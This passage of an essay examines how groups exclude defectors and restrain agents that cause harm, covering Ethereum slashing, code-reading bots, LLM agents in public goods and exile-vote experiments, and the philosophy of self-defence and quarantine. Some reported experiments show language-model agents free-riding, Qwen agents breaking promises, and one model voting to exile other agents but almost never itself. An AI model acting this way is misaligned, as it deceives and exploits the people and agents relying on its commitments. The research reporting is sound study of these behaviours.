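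### Fining and ejecting members

Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments, uses this kind of proof to punish defectors. Each member, called a validator, puts down a deposit and signs votes on which payments to add to the record. Votes count in proportion to deposits. Otherwise, a cheat could register ten thousand computers and outvote everyone else. If a validator signs two conflicting votes, another member can submit both as evidence. The network then destroys part of the validator's deposit, a penalty called slashing, and removes the validator, which can then no longer vote.

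A new block of payments becomes final once validators with two-thirds of all deposits have voted for it. If two conflicting blocks became final, the two groups of voters would overlap by at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of all deposits. Everyone in the overlap would have signed a forbidden combination of votes, so the network could identify and slash them. The penalty is larger when many validators break the rules at about the same time, because that looks more like an attack than one operator's mistake.

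A validator that stops voting leaves no such evidence. Its owner may be sabotaging the network, or the computer may have crashed. Ethereum therefore doesn't slash it and normally charges it only small amounts. Most of the defectors in earlier examples were more like this validator. A farmer who doesn't turn up to dig the ditch, for example, leaves no signed, contradictory statements as evidence.

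### Programs that read each other's code

Agents can also refuse to cooperate with defectors as part of their own decision rule, without a network to punish them. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds managed by AI systems, each with $10,000 to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both spend their money against global warming, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. But a fund that cleans streets while the other fights global warming gets 50,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the players in the standard version, each system can read the other's code before it decides.

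The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that this is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

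A program called FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't, so no program can exploit it as long as FairBot's proofs are sound. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, since each might wait for the other.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and so will cooperate itself, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S, and both FairBots cooperate. The circularity that Mintoff found in the definition of a constrained maximiser therefore need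 not be a problem, at least for programs.

Barasz and colleagues prefer another program, PrudentBot, which adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would also defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. With the payoffs from the example with two caps, the program on the left gets:

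| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, scoring 3 and leaving it with 0, even though CooperateBot hasn't broken any terms. An agent can therefore be safe from defectors and cooperate reliably with others like itself, yet still exploit agents that always cooperate.

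Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with a deliberately silly example. Suppose you have a cold, and the virus could mutate and make you much sicker but almost certainly won't. Formally, the virus is cooperating with you, but you wouldn't repay it by infecting your friends. The example is convincing for viruses, but much less so for a child who trusts everyone. They concede that if we cared about viruses nearly as much as about our friends, the payoffs would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. An inclusive objective gives CooperateBot's payoff that kind of weight, so with the payoffs above, an agent that maximised the total would cooperate with CooperateBot.

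Programs that can read code can also exclude others for any reason. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore penalises programs that protect themselves from defectors.

These results don't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Barasz and colleagues point out that the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly enormous computations. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program that cooperates with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs always cooperate, after about 100 nested simulations on average, but a program that always defects can exploit this one 1% of the time. Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave by reading the billions of numbers that make it up, so researchers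 have to observe it.

### Agents that learn to sanction

Some earlier researchers trained simple agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues studied agents that gathered berries, some of them poisonous, and could punish those who ate forbidden ones. The agents learned to enforce the useful taboo better when a harmless berry was also taboo, because the pointless rule gave them more practice at enforcement. In 2023 Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learned what their group disapproved of by watching whom it punished, and gave them a built-in motive to punish the same things. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they made the group better off.

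Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation before they play. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave them the same choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, they could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. Including the tokens set aside for sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

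| | Average contribution | Earnings per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 18.3 | Not given | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They contributed less than the older kind, and o1-mini often wrote that it would earn most by free-riding. All the models preferred rewards to punishments. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. These losses may be why the o3-mini agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only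 one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting, and they tested all the models in early 2025.

The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less clear among newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models of both kinds in four one-off dilemmas, and all of them defected throughout. This may be partly because the instructions gave them selfish goals and there were no later rounds.

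Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways. Contracts, which let players agree to pay one another for particular actions, and mediators worked best. A mediator is a third party that can choose on a player's behalf. It might cooperate for two players if both hand over their decision, but defect for a player who hands it over alone. This protects players from defectors much as FairBot's rule does, but without requiring them to read code. Repeating the game also helped, but cooperation fell drastically when partners changed, even though players could see a new partner's record. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), however, reports that a reputation system prevented cooperation from collapsing among language-model agents.

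### Managers and fines

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one of five agents the power to reward and fine the others. With no manager and no communication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in every round, Grok 3 in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus in none. When there was a manager and the agents could communicate, Grok always contributed and Qwen did so 56% to 76% of the time, though Qwen kept breaking its promises.

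Groups could cope with a few defectors even without a manager. Four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept cooperation at 99.5% for all 20 rounds. But when mixed groups included Qwen and Grok agents, both drifted towards contributing nothing.

These percentages overstate how generous the groups were, because Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. Claude scored 100% while contributing an average of 10 tokens out of 20. The results also varied between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment without a manager or communication, but 55.5% in another with apparently the same conditions.

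Letting every agent punish can reduce cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran Fehr and Gächter's version of the public goods game with small open-weight models. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by up to 53% of the agents' endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment, and did not change in two that never punished. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports the opposite result for one model, whose agents punished early and then kept contributing more without further punishment. Both results may depend on details that shouldn't matter. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

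Language models may also respond to the future differently from people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that models of the Qwen 2.5 family didn't defect in the last round even when told it was the last. The students at Brown, by contrast, stopped contributing once nobody could vote them out. If an agent takes no account of how many rounds are left, a threat of future expulsion may not be what makes it cooperate.

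### Exile by vote

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own laws, including laws that expelled members. Agents shared a lake in groups of five, and each agent could propose a law as a short program, which took effect if a majority voted for it. He used eight models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each agent needed 7 fish a round, so a group needed 35. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 a round, enough for four agents.

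The agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Under the ordinary rules, about 17% of proposals would have expelled a member whom the preview named, and only 1.6% of those passed. When Rehm repeatedly put one exile law to agents, 8% of votes favoured it if the preview named the agent who would be removed, and 55% if the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Models' votes also depended on who would be exiled. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for 85% of its own exile laws when they named another agent and 3% when they named Qwen itself.

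The exiled agents had mostly done nothing wrong. Like Treutlein's player 3, they lost access because the others would do better without them. Rehm counts a community as surviving intact if nobody starves, even if it has expelled someone, so the exiles' losses don't count in his measure. Allowing the models to reason at length raised survival in the harshest version from 2.5% to 27.5%, but every community that survived this way had removed members. Starting with a reserve of 100 fish raised survival by the same amount, and ten of those 40 communities kept all five members, so the reserve is better for an inclusive objective.

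The experiments do not yet show whether newer models are better or worse at dealing with defectors, because they use different games and instructions and none includes the strongest models available by autumn 2026. They do suggest that a group's rules matter at least as much as which model its members run on.

### Who would remove an agent from a shared platform?

All these experiments had a fixed list of members. On an open platform, such as an online market, the owner of an expelled agent could register it again under a new name within seconds, so the threat of expulsion wouldn't deter defection. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained in 2001 that when new names are free, people have reason to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones.

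A platform could ask each newcomer for a deposit, as Ethereum does. In the four-player game, a defector gained 12 tokens, so a deposit of more than 12 would deter it if the others always caught it. If they caught it half the time, the deposit would have to exceed 24. Honest members would eventually get their money back, but those who couldn't afford the deposit would have no access.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed linking an agent's actions to a legally recognised person or company, and letting others check certified claims about how the agent behaves. They also proposed shared channels for reporting incidents and ways to undo an agent's harmful actions.

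Someone would still have to act on the reports. A market can close an agent's account, but it may not know what the agent did elsewhere. The model's developer can cut off a customer everywhere, though it would lose that customer's fees. It can't cut off people who run a downloaded copy of the model on their own computers. Markets could share a list of banned agents, which would make expulsion a much stronger threat but also make a mistaken ban much more harmful.

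A court could instead fine the owner. This would work even if the agent did not respond to penalties, because the owner has money to lose and can switch the agent off. But someone would have to trace the agent to its owner, and the court would need authority over that owner.

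## What is owed to agents that harm without being responsible for it?

When a wild lion kills a farmer's goats, a court has no owner to fine. The lion isn't a defector, because it has never accepted the terms of any scheme and, unlike the Babyeaters, who could at least discuss a treaty, it can't understand them. The same is true of the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, if they count as agents at all, and of a man with advanced dementia who hits his nurse.

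Defenders of inclusive objectives justified excluding agents that break the terms of cooperation, but this doesn't cover agents that aren't responsible for the harm they do. Forfeiture doesn't cover them either, because an agent can lose a right through wrongdoing only if it is responsible for its actions. Farmers still have to protect their goats from predators, and doctors still have to kill bacteria. Anyone who gives weight to every agent needs another reason to allow restraining or killing them, and has to decide what a restrained agent should get in return.

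### Killing an equal

In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the American philosopher Paul Taylor proposed one of the most inclusive schemes, in which every living thing, including plants and microbes, has the same inherent worth. Abplanalp (2013), in a review of the book, lists the four beliefs behind this view: humans belong to the community of life on the same terms as other living things, all species depend on one another, every organism pursues its own good in its own way, and humans are not inherently superior. A pine tree's life can go well or badly even though the tree doesn't want anything.

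Taylor's rules forbid people to harm wild organisms, interfere with them or deceive them, and require people to make up for any damage they do. He added five principles for conflicts between humans and other organisms. The first, self-defence, allows people to kill an organism that threatens their life or basic health. According to *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, a set of teaching notes, people must try to avoid the conflict and must use the least harmful defence. Campers in bear country would therefore have to hang their food out of reach and try pepper spray before a rifle.

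Under Taylor's principle of self-defence, a woman with tuberculosis may take an antibiotic because the bacteria threaten her life, however many there are. Taylor didn't add up the worth of the organisms on each side. If only the total mattered and each bacterium had the same worth as she does, she could never take the antibiotic, because she may carry billions of them. Taylor also told people to keep the wrongs they do to a minimum, but Abplanalp notes that this second principle protects harmless organisms.

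Critics object that if humans may kill whatever threatens them, calling species equal makes no practical difference. In *Against Biospherical Egalitarianism* (1995), French argues that Taylor falls back on ranking species whenever their interests conflict. Taylor's answer was that the principle of self-defense also lets people defend themselves against other humans, even innocent ones, and that killing an attacker doesn't imply he was worth less. In *Are All Species Equal?* (1998), Schmidtz similarly argues on Taylor's behalf that a soldier who kills an enemy to save his own life need not regard the enemy as an inferior form of life, and that the same is true of someone who kills a bear.

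People can accept self-defence against animals without accepting Taylor's theory. The philosopher James Sterba, who also treats species as equals, has a principle that allows people to kill a rabid dog. APA's *Animal Rights Terrorism and Pacifism* (2018) notes that even strong defenders of animal rights, such as Tom Regan and Gary Francione, accept that it is often permissible to kill dangerous animals.

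Taylor's answer seems right about the bear, and the bear's equality still obliges the campers to hang up their food. The objection is stronger when the organism is harmless. Taylor would let people clear trees to build a library, provided they clear as few as possible and make amends, perhaps by protecting a forest elsewhere. Nobody would let them kill ten harmless people for a library on those terms. Schmidtz adds that if all species are equal, killing a cow is no worse than killing a potato, which he thinks can't be right. So a scheme can give a dangerous organism full moral weight and still let people kill it, but it is hard to believe that Taylor gave every organism the same weight.

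### Lions and gazelles

Self-defence justifies a woman in shooting a lion that is attacking her, but not one that is attacking a gazelle. Taylor would have told her to leave the lion and the gazelle alone. According to Evans in *With Respect for Nature*, Taylor thought it bad but not immoral when a wild falcon kills a mouse, since the falcon is not a moral agent. A falconer who sends the bird after the mouse does wrong.

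In *The Meat Eaters*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2010) argues that suffering is just as bad for an animal when a lion causes it as when humans do. We therefore have a reason to prevent it, though a weaker one than our reason not to cause it. He supposes that people could let carnivorous species die out gradually and replace them with new herbivores, or change their genes so that they evolved into herbivores. He concludes that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to become extinct, as long as this wouldn't cause more harm than it prevented.

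McMahan doesn't recommend trying this now. He concedes that we know too little about the effects, and that without predators, herbivores might multiply until they starved. He also doesn't propose to punish lions, or even necessarily to harm any. In one of his examples, a chemical in the animals' food makes them sterile but lengthens their lives. The living lions would keep their moral weight, but no new ones would be born.

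Some people would still mourn the species. McMahan cites Ronald Dworkin's observation that we treat animal species as sacred, but replies that a species is only a collection of individuals, with imprecise boundaries. Species are usually defined by whether their members can breed together, and he sees no reason why that ability should give donkeys as a group a special value that mules lack.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka defend the opposite policy in *Zoopolis* (2011). They give all animals the right not to be killed or harmed for human benefit, and add further rights that depend on how a group of animals lives. They argue that domesticated animals are members of our society and can learn its norms, so they should have health care and protection from predators. Wild animals should have sovereignty over their territory, much as a foreign nation does. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*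 (2013), Donaldson and Kymlicka explain that a lion and a gazelle can share this right without liking each other, because both depend on the same plain and sovereignty protects it from people who would plough it up.

Donaldson and Kymlicka would allow outsiders to help wild animal communities in some cases. Cormier and Rossi's *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis* lists three conditions: a catastrophe has struck the community, the help supports its sovereignty, and the community doesn't reject the help. Stopping a plague could meet all three. Donaldson and Kymlicka think ending predation would not meet them, because it would mean keeping animals in separate enclosures and controlling how they move and breed. They see predation as a challenge that wild animals have evolved to handle.

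The philosopher Oscar Horta replies that most animals die in pain soon after birth, so their communities resemble failed states. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that Honduras has a far higher murder rate than Japan, but nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer. Cormier and Rossi find this comparison weak, citing an estimate that predators kill between 51% and 82% of the Thomson's gazelles that join the Serengeti population each year. Hondurans may also bring their murder rate down, but gazelles can't plan a better defence against predators.

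Cormier and Rossi still favour leaving wild animals alone, because people don't know how to intervene without doing greater harm. McMahan agrees, so the dispute is mostly about what people should do if they learned how. Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, proposes treating wild animals as living in protected states instead of sovereign ones, partly because human governments need to stop their own citizens from harming the animals.

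McMahan's worry about starvation matters here because, if the number of gazelles stays the same from year to year, as many die as are born, whatever kills them. Removing the lions then helps only if the gazelles die less painfully or have fewer young. Somebody would probably have to limit their births, which would require much of the control that Donaldson and Kymlicka object to. An inclusive objective that adds up welfare counts every gazelle, so it can't permanently rule out removing the lions and limiting births, but at present it gives a stronger reason to stop people from destroying the plain.

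### People who can't be blamed

We don't resent a lion for hunting, and in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) the British philosopher P. F. Strawson described how we can come to see some people in a similar way. We normally react to what others do with gratitude, resentment or forgiveness, because we take their actions to express goodwill or ill will towards us. With someone who is severely deranged, we may give up these reactions and take the "objective attitude", seeing the person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson wrote that we may still pity, fear or fight such a person, but we can't quarrel with him.

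A nurse can take the objective attitude towards a patient and still care very much whether he is in pain, so the attitude doesn't remove his moral weight. But it usually gives him less say. If staff regard his complaint as a symptom, they may not listen to what he is complaining about. Strawson also noticed that people can take this attitude towards normal adults, sometimes to escape the strain of dealing with them, so the fact that someone is being managed is no evidence that he needs to be.

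Deciding that an attacker isn't to blame doesn't settle how much force people may use against him. In 1973 the legal scholar George Fletcher imagined that your companion in a lift goes berserk and attacks you with a knife. Blustein, in *Proportionality and the Psychotic Aggressor*, reports that Fletcher denied that defensive force must be in proportion to the threat. Blustein finds Fletcher's view implausible and argues for a rule of proportion that distinguishes sane attackers from psychotic ones. Under such a rule, you might have to accept a broken wrist if the only alternative were killing the man in the lift, but not if it were killing a sane robber.

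McMahan (1994) observes in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* that people are confident that they may sometimes kill in self-defence but uncertain why. The most famous disagreement is over whether you may kill someone who threatens your life without doing anything. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards you as you lie on your deck. If the man lands on you, he will live and you will die. You can move your awning to deflect him, but then he will die.

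Thomson thought that if a man is falling toward you and will kill you when he lands, you may move your awning to deflect him, even if this kills him. He would violate your right not to be killed, so he has no right that you not kill him, even though he isn't at fault. But she thought you may not kill a bystander to save yourself, because the bystander is not about to violate any right of yours.

Michael Otsuka disagreed in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994). He argued that the falling man violates nobody's rights, because he has no more control over his fall than a stone has. The man is therefore morally in the same position as a bystander in the way, whom you may not kill. Otsuka extended this to attackers who are not responsible for what they do, such as the man in the lift. *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (Bertram 2003) discusses a later book in which Otsuka returned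 to the subject.

Otsuka seems right that a falling man violates no one's rights. His conclusion is much harder to accept, since it would require a woman to let a deranged stranger kill her if killing him were the only way to stop him. Perhaps she may give her own life some priority over a stranger's, but then we need to explain why she may not kill a bystander to save herself. One possible reason is that killing an attacker only stops a harm that he would cause, whereas killing a bystander uses or sacrifices someone whose absence would have left her no worse off. This reason fits less well when a bystander is blocking her only way out, because he also makes her worse off by being there.

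An inclusive objective that adds up welfare gives a third answer. If one innocent man attacks her, and their lives are equally good, the total is the same whichever of them dies. If two innocent men attack her together, the total is higher when she lets them kill her, but Thomson would allow her to kill both. To give every agent full moral weight and still let the woman defend herself, one therefore needs a right of self-defence that doesn't depend on the total, as Taylor needed one for the bacteria.

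### Quarantine

People usually have more time than the woman on her deck, and can restrain a dangerous person without killing him. Derk Pereboom, in *Living without Free Will* (2001), and Gregg Caruso, in *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021), compare such restraint to quarantine. A health officer may isolate someone with a deadly infection even though he isn't to blame for catching it. They argue that the state may likewise restrain a dangerous offender to protect others, whether or not he deserves it. Both doubt that anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve punishment, so they apply the model to burglars too. Someone who doesn't share that doubt can still apply the model to a man who can't understand what he is doing.

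The comparison has several consequences:

- The state must choose the least restrictive measure that gives enough protection. If a man has seizures at the wheel, it should take away his driving licence, not lock him up.
- It must not make his life harsher than protection requires.
- It should try to cure him, as a hospital treats the patients it isolates.
- He loses his freedom for other people's benefit, so they owe him something in return.

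Caruso also stresses prevention, since a health service that only isolated the sick and never cleaned the water would be doing its job badly.

An inclusive objective that adds up welfare leads to something similar, although Pereboom and Caruso rest their case on the right of self-defence. Suppose a year in custody lowers a man's welfare by 10 units, and an attack by him would lower his victim's by 100. A year of supervision in the community would lower the man's welfare by 3 units and cut the chance of an attack by three-quarters. If his chance of attacking someone in a year of freedom is p, the expected loss is 100p if he is free, 3 + 25p if he is supervised and 10 if he is in custody.

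| Chance of an attack if free | Loss if free | Loss under supervision | Loss in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **2** | 3.5 | 10 |
| 16% | 16 | **7** | 10 |
| 60% | 60 | 18 | **10** |

With these numbers, he should go free if the chance is below 4%, live under supervision between 4% and 28%, and stay in custody above that. The man's own losses count in full. If they counted for nothing, custody would always look best.

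Mary Mallon's case, which Judith Walzer Leavitt recounts in *Typhoid Mary* (1996), shows what can go wrong. Mallon was a cook in New York who carried typhoid without feeling ill and didn't believe she was infecting anyone. Health officials isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910, when she promised to stop cooking. She found work in a laundry, which paid less, and later went back to cooking. After an outbreak at a hospital where she worked, officials isolated her again in 1915, and she remained on an island in the East River until she died in 1938.

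When she broke her promise, Mallon became something like a defector, though she had accepted the terms in order to be released and may never have thought them justified. A pension equal to a cook's wages might have protected the city with far less hardship for her. It would also have been fair, because she was giving up her trade for other people's safety.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks compensation makes the model unworkable. He argued in 2011 that if nobody deserves punishment, prisons would have to be as pleasant as life outside, and that such "funishment" would deter no one. This is a serious problem for Pereboom and Caruso's treatment of burglars, who might commit crimes to get in. It matters much less for people who can't respond to threats, because harsh conditions wouldn't deter them anyway.

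### Detention without an end

Mallon's 23 years on the island raise the most common worry about quarantine, that it may never end. C. S. Lewis objected in a 1949 essay that a deserved sentence has a limit, but a cure takes as long as the experts say. Pereboom and Caruso can answer that the state has to release people once they stop being dangerous, and has to show that they still are. That protects people who recover, but in the example above, a man whose chance of attacking stays at 30% would remain in custody for life.

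Giving up the quarantine model wouldn't remove this problem. In 1975 police in Washington arrested Michael Jones for trying to steal a jacket. He was found not guilty by reason of insanity, and in 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could hold him for longer than the one year he could have served if convicted, until he had recovered or was no longer dangerous. The court reasoned that the maximum sentence was irrelevant because he wasn't being punished.

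The duty to treat can also become a formality. Since the 1990s, Minnesota has detained people it considers sexually dangerous in a programme that offers treatment, often after they have finished their prison sentences. A federal judge found in 2015 that the programme held more than 700 people and had never fully discharged anyone. He ruled it unconstitutional, but an appeals court reversed him in 2017. If the state detains people because they can recover, and none of them leaves, either the treatment isn't working or the state is failing to recognise when people have recovered.

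An upper limit on detention would prevent some of these injustices, but it would also release a few people whom everyone expects to attack again. It may be better to improve the conditions of detention over time. The longer the state holds a man who has done nothing blameworthy, the more he has given up for others, and the stronger his claim to a decent home, visitors and work while detained.

### Can dangerous people change?

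How long people have to be detained depends largely on whether treatment works. Many psychologists used to think treatment was useless or even harmful for psychopaths. Marnie Rice and colleagues (1992) followed up men from a therapeutic community in a maximum-security hospital in Ontario, where patients ran much of the therapy themselves. Among psychopaths, 78% of those who had been through the programme committed another violent offence, compared with 55% of similar men who had gone to prison instead. The programme seemed to help the other patients, of whom 22% committed another violent offence, compared with 39% of similar men who had gone to prison. The psychopaths may have learned in the programme to manipulate people more skilfully.

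The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin takes boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons can't control. Its staff think punishment and defiance tend to reinforce each other, so they try to break the cycle with intensive therapy and with privileges that depend on each day's behaviour. *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features* (Caldwell et al., 2006) compared 56 boys treated this way with 85 who had the usual treatment in other institutions. All scored high on a checklist of psychopathic traits. Over two years, the boys who had the usual treatment were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence in the community.

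Another comparison followed 248 boys, 101 of them from Mendota, for about four and a half years after release. Barbara Bradley Hagerty reported the results in *The Atlantic* in 2017:

| | Mendota | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Committed any new offence | 64% | 97% |
| Committed a violent offence | 36% | 60% |
| People killed | 0 | 16 |

These differences are large, but staff decided which boys stayed at Mendota rather than assigning them at random. Caldwell and colleagues adjusted for the differences between the groups that they could measure, but they may have missed others, such as how willing a boy was to take part. Some of the researchers also worked at Mendota. The records leave out offences that never led to charges, and a boy with psychopathic traits at 16 won't necessarily have them at 30. Even if the results are taken at face value, more than a third of the treated boys went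 on to commit a violent offence.

Later work gives some support to the idea that such people can change. Mark Olver and colleagues (2013) studied 152 high-risk violent men in a Canadian treatment programme and found that those who made more progress committed fewer violent offences afterwards, even after allowing for their psychopathy scores. The study had no untreated group, so some of these men might have improved anyway. In Portugal, Diana Ribeiro da Silva and colleagues (2021) compared detained boys who had twenty sessions of compassion-based therapy with boys who did not. Psychopathic traits fell more in the treated group, but lower questionnaire scores do not show that the boys harmed fewer people.

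The evidence justifies trying to treat young offenders with these traits, but not assuming that any particular treatment works. The Ontario programme may have made its psychopathic patients more dangerous, which would have harmed their later victims and any patients the police caught. A state that owes detained people treatment therefore owes them a proper test of it, preferably with random assignment when there are more patients than places.

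Treatment can also change what others may expect of someone. Strawson noted that parents treat a small child partly as someone to manage and partly as someone who is beginning to answer for what he does. Staff at Mendota have to treat the boys there in much the same way. A boy who learns to keep an agreement regains some access and some say, and if he later breaks one, people can reasonably call him a defector.

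## How should a group guard against excluding the wrong agents?

Staff at Mendota see each boy every day, so they usually know who has broken an agreement. Most groups know far less about their members and have to rely on reports, records or automatic checks, which are sometimes wrong. A group that expels someone by mistake takes access away from an agent that kept the terms. The argument for excluding defectors can't justify that, and an inclusive objective has to count that agent's loss in full.

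### Few defectors, many suspects

Suppose an online market has 1,000 members, 10 of whom are defectors. Its fraud test catches 9 of the defectors and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 honest members, which is 49.5 people on average. About 15% of the members it flags are therefore defectors.

That percentage depends on how common defectors are, which statisticians call the base rate.

| Defectors among 1,000 members | Defectors flagged | Honest members flagged | Defectors as a share of those flagged |
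|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

A flagged member is therefore less likely to be a cheat in a group whose members mostly behave well. A market that has already removed most of its cheats should become slower to expel people, even if its managers feel their success justifies trusting the test more.

With 10 defectors, a market that expelled everyone the test flagged would lose 5.5 honest members for each defector it removed. This raises total welfare only if removing a defector does more than 5.5 times as much good as expelling an honest member does harm. An airline might accept that ratio to keep a bomber off a plane, but a market worried about fake handbags shouldn't. A contract theorist would say that the honest members have forfeited nothing, so they have a complaint even if total welfare rises.

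A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. An equally accurate second test would flag 8.1 of the 9 defectors flagged by the first, and about 2.5 of the 49.5 honest members. About 77% of those who failed both tests would be defectors. The market would miss roughly one more defector than with a single test, but exclude 47 fewer honest people. But errors often aren't independent. If both tests flag people who trade at 3 a.m. because thieves often do, a nurse on night shifts will fail both.

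A group should treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, or perhaps to hold a payment for a few days, but not to expel anyone.

### One mistake between two honest players

Mistakes also do damage between just two agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Bill and Rose, who each had a cap the other wanted, could play the game every week with new caps. If both use tit-for-tat and neither makes a mistake, they both give every time and each get 2 per round. The table shows what happens if Bill means to give in round 2 but forgets.

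| Round | Bill, tit-for-tat | Rose, tit-for-tat | Bill, contrite | Rose, contrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| 2 | Keeps by mistake | Gives | Keeps by mistake | Gives |
| 3 | Gives | Keeps | Gives | Keeps |
| 4 | Keeps | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| 5 | Gives | Keeps | Gives | Gives |

Under tit-for-tat, Rose keeps her cap in round 3 in response to Bill's mistake, Bill keeps his in round 4 in response to her, and they go on taking turns. Each gets 3 and 0 alternately, an average of 1.5. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both keeping their caps, which earns them 1 each. In a long game with occasional mistakes, they would spend a quarter of the time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns. They would still average 1.5 each, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

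A contrite player accepts retaliation he provoked. Bill knows he slipped in round 2, so he doesn't strike back when Rose retaliates in round 3, and they are cooperating again by round 4. This works only if Bill knows he was at fault. If he gave his cap and the post lost it, he would see Rose's retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

Generous tit-for-tat doesn't require anyone to know whose fault a defection was. If each player forgives a defection one time in three, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. But Rose can't be too generous. By keeping his cap, Bill gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if she retaliates. If she forgives with probability g, his expected loss is 2(1 − g), so in a long game he does better to cheat if g is above one half.

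*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested how people handle such mistakes. In a laboratory at Harvard, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner had defected on purpose.

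Players were more patient when mistakes were possible. In the sessions where cooperation gave the partner 8 points, 42% of players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection when the computer reversed no choices, compared with 77% when it reversed one in sixteen and 66% when it reversed one in eight. Many players said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

Fudenberg and colleagues then worked out how well each strategy would do against the mix of strategies people seemed to be using. The table gives the expected points from one partnership.

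| Strategy | Partner gains 3 | Partner gains 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Cooperate until anyone defects, then always defect | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 28.13 |

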